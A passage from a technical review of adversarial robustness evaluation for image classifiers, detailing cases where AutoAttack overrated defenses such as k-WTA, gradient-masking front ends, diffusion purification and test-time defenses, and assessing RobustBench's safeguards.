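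More seriously, nearly all the models in these studies are similar. AutoAE's test set consisted of leading RobustBench models, most of them adversarially trained networks with useful gradients. A search that rewards additional successes per step on such models is unlikely to select Square Attack, even when it is available. The resulting ensemble may be faster and slightly more accurate than AutoAttack across most of the leaderboard, but much worse on a model like k-WTA.

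## Which defenses has AutoAttack substantially overrated?

AutoAttack's largest documented errors are on networks with masked gradients, randomized models, models that process each image in many steps, and models that refuse to label suspicious images. For three of these defenses, the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was between 47 and 73 percentage points higher than with a later attack. RobustBench would have rejected most of the models discussed here, but AutoAttack is public, and researchers also run it on defenses that the leaderboard doesn't accept.

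### An automatic search for adaptive attacks

An expert attacking a new defense usually combines known techniques. Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), automated much of this work. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A3, is different from a later method called Adaptive Auto Attack. It assembles attacks from three sets of components:

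- Eight attack algorithms, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack, with adjustable settings.
- Changes to the network, which remove a layer or replace its gradient with an approximation. A3 builds the altered image on the changed network, then tests it on the original defense.
- Five loss functions, which can use logits or probabilities and can target a chosen class.

A3 first tries the possible network changes with APGD-CE and keeps the best one. It then tests 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, using earlier results to propose promising settings. It tests the best 16 combinations on 200 images and the best four on 400. A3 adds the winner to its ensemble, sets aside the images that the winner breaks, and searches again on the rest. The standard search produces three attacks.

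Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 defenses. They used AutoAttack's rand version on randomized models and supplied approximate gradients where a defense had none, so AutoAttack had more help than in an ordinary run. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two tools differed by at most 0.08 points. On ten other defenses, A3's robust accuracy was at least three points lower:

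| Defense | l∞ limit | AutoAttack | A3 | Within RobustBench's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz et al., detector | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% | no, can refuse an image |
| k-WTA, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% | yes |
| Guo et al., input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | no, gradients |
| JEM with JPEG compression and Reverse Sigmoid | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% | no, gradients |
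| JEM with random rotation | 8/255 | 22.29% | 13.45% | no, randomized |
| k-WTA | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | yes |
| Wu et al. with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% | no, randomized |
| Hu et al., detector | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% | no, can refuse an image |
| Metzen et al., detector | 4/255 | 6.17% | 3.04% | no, can refuse an image |
| k-WTA, adversarially trained, second model | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | yes |

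None of RobustBench's three restrictions mentions detectors, but the leaderboard covers only classifiers that give every image a label.

The Stutz defense rejects images on which the classifier has low confidence, so an attack has to make the classifier assign a wrong label with high confidence. AutoAttack stops working on an image once the label is wrong, even if the wrong class has a probability of 0.40 and the correct class 0.38. The defense can still reject such an image, which probably explains most of AutoAttack's overestimate of its robustness. A3 selected a loss that widens the gap between the two most probable classes, and combined it with a version of Square Attack that used the DLR loss.

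The defense's designers had already measured 36.9% with their own adaptive attack, and 31.6% after adding black-box attacks. Someone who preferred AutoAttack's 77.64% because it came from a standard test would have chosen a very bad estimate over a fairly good one.

On its own, JEM had 5.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding JPEG compression and Reverse Sigmoid, a layer that distorts the output scores, raised this to 15.27%. A3 removed the Reverse Sigmoid layer before computing gradients and lowered robust accuracy to 5.24%, so nearly all the apparent gain came from obfuscation.

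A3's automated search still missed stronger attacks. With its usual time limit of a few seconds per image, A3 lowered the robust accuracy of the first adversarially trained k-WTA network only to 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The resulting attack took 38 hours, while AutoAttack took less than three. A3 also left the Hu defense at 3.07%, although Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it to 0% with an attack they designed by hand.

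### A front end that hides the gradient

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced severe gradient masking with ordinary components. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser consists of convolutional layers and a skip connection that adds the original image to their output. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained the denoiser with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass through the data.

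A ResNet-18 with a front end added before it correctly labeled 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 88% under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's white-box attacks. The front end barely changed the images, and the classifier kept its accuracy. The gradient attacks failed even though every part of the model was differentiable and it had skip connections, which normally help gradients flow through a network. The model's true robustness was close to zero. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 1%, and PGD with gradients estimated by finite differences reduced it to 5%.

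An adaptive attack was simple because the front end did so little. The attacker could build adversarial examples on the classifier alone and submit them to the complete model.

Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models into a randomized ensemble, which picks one at random for each prediction. The results below are for classifiers that also had adversarial training at ε = 2/255. The attacks were run on 500 images with a limit of 8/255. Each AutoAttack row gives the accuracy left after that attack and the ones above it.

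| Evaluation | One model | Randomized ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| APGD-CE | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| APGD-T, or APGD-DLR for the ensemble | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| FAB-T | 92.4% | – |
| Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Examples built without the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

For the single model, Square Attack contributed 51.4 points, which showed that something was badly wrong, but AutoAttack's combined score was still at least 25 points too high. For the ensemble, the score was more than 72 points too high.

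AutoAttack's warning about randomized models directs users to the rand version, which uses only gradient attacks and would have given this ensemble a score of about 92.4%. Boytsov and colleagues write that the warning is easy to miss and that they had themselves applied AutoAttack to a randomized defense without knowing it could fail. They added Square Attack to the rand version by hand, but this lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

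Square Attack failed because consecutive queries could go to different networks, which made it hard to tell whether a new square had helped. It failed even without the front ends. An ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, while a single ResNet-18 kept 1%. PGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2% because the ensemble's gradients were usable.

AutoAttack can handle randomness when the gradients are informative. On three randomized ensembles of different architectures, all without front ends, it measured robust accuracies of 29%, 42% and 47%, slightly below the average for each ensemble's individual networks under PGD. It failed badly only when masked gradients stopped the white-box attacks and randomness also stopped Square Attack.

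RobustBench would have excluded the randomized ensemble but admitted the single model, which is deterministic and differentiable and runs no optimization loop. Square Attack's contribution was more than 250 times the threshold for a warning.

### Diffusion-based purification

A purification defense cleans each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. DiffPure, a prominent example, adds random noise to drown out the attacker's changes. It then removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images.

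A white-box attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which saves memory by relying on a numerical solver, but the solver's errors can make the gradient inaccurate. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps and computed the gradient of this shorter process directly. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the direct gradient.

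Lee and Kim also compared AutoAttack with PGD using the improved gradients. Their PGD ran for 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each step. ADP, another purification defense, removes noise with a related generative model.

| Defense and limit | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, l∞, 8/255 | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| ADP, l∞, 8/255 | 59.53% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure, l2, 0.5 | 81.70% | 79.45% |
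| ADP, l2, 0.5 | 79.57% | 73.32% |

The l∞ gaps are large, and other researchers have measured values similar to the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024) avoided the memory problem by recomputing intermediate results when needed, and measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 41% to 46% with 100 denoising steps.

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on these defenses to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found a simpler cause in the flaw described earlier, where the rand version's code accepts an altered image after a single wrong label. The paper's modified version of AutoAttack evaluated each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy, and it did about as well as PGD with averaging. Some of the overestimate therefore came from how AutoAttack selected images,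 which is easier to fix than a failed search.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all the random outcomes can give the attack conflicting directions. They also object to testing each altered image only once, because a real attacker could submit it again.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the apparent robustness of purification defenses to inaccurate gradients and the same one-run evaluation. It reports that these defenses collapse once the evaluation allows for repeated submissions. This is a harder standard than accuracy on one random run, so the difference from an AutoAttack score is not due only to AutoAttack's error.

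*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure and 90.10% for its own purification defense under an attack from the DiffBreak work. That attack makes smooth, large-scale changes with no l∞ or l2 limit, so these results can't be used to correct an AutoAttack score at 8/255.

Thorough tests of purification take a lot of compute. In a small experiment with a purifier that used only nine diffusion steps, *Keep It Real* estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. The attack processed 16 images a day on each A100 GPU. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take 625 GPU-days.

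These unreliable scores are still used to compare defenses. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses, and it uses PGD with averaging for much of its evaluation. But it still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare purification with adversarial training. If AutoAttack still overestimates purification more than adversarial training in this setting, the comparison will favor purification.

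DiffPure and ADP are both randomized, so RobustBench's rules exclude them.

### Defenses that adapt during classification

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defenses, including ADP, that adjust the image or the network each time they classify an image. All nine papers had overestimated robustness, and four of the defenses made an already robust classifier worse. The extra computation made classification 2 to 518 times slower.

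The designers had used various attacks, so not all of these errors came from AutoAttack. AutoAttack did contribute to two of the inflated figures because of what it returns when it fails.

Kang and colleagues added a neural ODE layer, whose output comes from a numerical equation solver, to a TRADES classifier. They reported 57.76% robust accuracy, compared with 53.69% for TRADES alone. In one test, they ran AutoAttack on TRADES and transferred the resulting images to the full defense. But AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example or if the classifier was already wrong, so most of the transferred images were unaltered.

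Croce and colleagues replaced the images transferred from AutoAttack with APGD's high-loss images, including ones that had failed to fool TRADES. This lowered accuracy on 1,000 images from 60.9% to 52.2%. TRADES alone had 53.9%, so the new layer had not improved robustness.

Direct attacks on this defense had also used inaccurate gradients from the adjoint method. When Lee and Kim reran AutoAttack with gradients computed through the solver's actual steps, accuracy fell to 49.28%, so AutoAttack was strong enough to expose the weakness once its gradients were accurate.

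Mao and colleagues made the same transfer error when evaluating their image-correcting defense. They measured 67.79% robust accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images but 64.64% under ordinary PGD, which is odd because AutoAttack is normally stronger. An adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy to 58.4%, one point below that of the classifier without the defense.

The anti-adversary defense of Alfarra and colleagues hides weaknesses from both gradient attacks and Square Attack. It changes every image to increase the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. This barely moves the decision boundary, but it makes the loss so flat that PGD and score-based attacks run into numerical problems. Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy on one model. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, robust accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defense.

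Like the score-altering defenses discussed earlier, this one can mislead all four of AutoAttack's attacks at once, but not a decision-based attack.

RobustBench's rule against optimization during classification excludes most of these defenses. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a neural ODE, which solves an equation without adjusting the image. RobustBench admitted another version of Kang's defense, the Stable Neural ODE entry that carries a Square Attack warning.

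### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defense without adversarial training that combines many views of an image. It makes noisy copies at several resolutions and feeds them to one network together. Separate classifiers then read the network's intermediate layers, and a function called CrossMax combines their scores:

1. For each layer, it subtracts the highest class score, so the layer's preferred class has a score of 0.
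2. For each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. It uses the third-highest remaining score for each class as the output.

These steps prevent one very confident layer from deciding the result. With them, a small change in the image can also affect which layer supplies a class's final score, much as it can switch the winners in k-WTA.

The defense seemed promising for reasons beyond its AutoAttack score. Attacks on it produced recognizable features of the target class, such as parts of a cat, as attacks on robust models often do. Its designers also replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average and found no critical loss of robustness, which they took as evidence against accidental gradient masking.

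Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking from both CrossMax and the random noise. They trained the defense with its official code and tested 100 images from each dataset at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
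| Same, built on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further tuning and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest early improvement came from replacing CrossMax with an ordinary average while building the adversarial examples, which then worked on the real defense. Even plain PGD beat AutoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to PGD's many steps helping against the noise. They report only a combined score for AutoAttack, which doesn't show how each of its attacks performed. If Square Attack ran, the noise would have interfered with its comparisons.

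An existing test could have shown the designers that the original evaluation was unreliable. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the same attack again. Any failure to find one is due to the attack, and the original evaluation found one for only 60% of images.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed image changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, discovered it. The bug mattered because a lower robust accuracy is a valid upper bound only if the altered images satisfy the threat model. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and used a separate program to check the saved images against the original defense.

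RobustBench would have excluded this defense because it is randomized, though a version with fixed noise could have qualified. Zhang and colleagues found that fixing the noise made the loss much smoother but left a significant local minimum that could trap a gradient attack.

### Thirteen defenses and no new techniques

Tramèr and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that designers often fail to break their own defenses. They broke all 13 published defenses they studied, even though the designers had tested each one with an adaptive attack. As Boytsov and colleagues note, Tramèr and colleagues also mentioned in passing that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several models that had almost none.

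Yao and colleagues describe three common changes in these attacks: better settings, a simpler network and a different loss. The 13 attacks used nine losses between them, so no single replacement for cross-entropy would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues draw on the same study to argue that breaking a defense now mostly requires applying known techniques thoroughly.

In several later cases, attacks succeeded by removing the protective component, building adversarial examples on what remained and transferring them to the complete model. This method works against the convolutional front end, CrossMax and the anti-adversary defense. AutoAttack does not include this method because it receives a finished model and cannot identify which component is the defense.

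One limit of the method is that an attacker can't remove the k-WTA activation and expect the rest of the network to behave the same way, because the activation runs throughout it. For ADP, averaging was more important. Croce and colleagues used only ten APGD steps but averaged 200 gradients at each one, and measured 33.7% robust accuracy, almost the same as Lee and Kim's result.

### Can defenses adapt to a fixed test?

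Defense designers know which attacks AutoAttack contains, and they can run it as often as they like before publishing. This selects for defenses that do well against those particular attacks, even if nobody tries to cheat.

Suppose a designer trains 20 versions of a defense, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. AutoAttack overstates the accuracy of 19 versions by 0.1 points and that of the last, which happens to have masked gradients, by 10 points. The designer will choose the version that scores 60%, even though it is no more robust than the others. The more versions people try, the more likely they are to find one that AutoAttack substantially overrates.

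Boytsov and colleagues' front end shows how easily such a version could arise. The same training recipe masked gradients every time, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several architectures. Yao and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem. They found that the attacks A3 selected used cross-entropy less often than DLR or hinge loss, and they suggest that adversarial training with cross-entropy may make models resistant to that loss in particular.

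*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) deliberately stops gradients from reaching the attacker by using operations that overwrite values in memory. It reports that these operations significantly increase white-box robust accuracy and suggests that other purification methods adopt the same preprocessing. Blocking the gradient calculation does not remove any adversarial examples, and a white-box attacker can get around it by rewriting the operation or approximating its gradient.

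These cases don't prove that AutoAttack's popularity caused the errors. Defenses with obfuscated gradients were common before AutoAttack existed, and designers rarely publish how many versions they discarded. The errors are also small for most adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, which suggests that competition has not led to widespread tuning among them. Still, the cases are a reason to distrust a high AutoAttack score more when the defense works in an unfamiliar way.

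### Do RobustBench's safeguards work?

In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues acknowledge that new defenses could be overadapted to AutoAttack. They guard against this with the entry restrictions, the Square Attack warning and external evaluations.

The restrictions would have kept out most of the badly overrated models. If detectors count as ineligible, they exclude seven of the ten defenses in the A3 table. They also exclude the randomized front-end ensemble, DiffPure, ADP and Ensemble everything everywhere. However, k-WTA and the single front-end model, which were also badly overrated, both qualify.

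The warning appears on RobustBench's k-WTA entry and would have appeared for the front-end model. But it depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so it may not appear for a deterministic model on which both kinds of attack fail. The overrated MeanSparse models on the leaderboard carry no such warning.

External evaluations can correct such errors, but someone has to run them and submit any better attack to the leaderboard. Automated search reduces the expert effort required but can still take many hours, as the 38-hour attack on k-WTA shows.

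These safeguards protect the leaderboard much better than they protect AutoAttack scores in papers. A designer can run AutoAttack on a randomized purifier, publish the result and compare it with RobustBench entries, even though the purifier would not have been eligible for the leaderboard. AutoAttack's checks may print a warning, but readers will see it only if the designer reports it.
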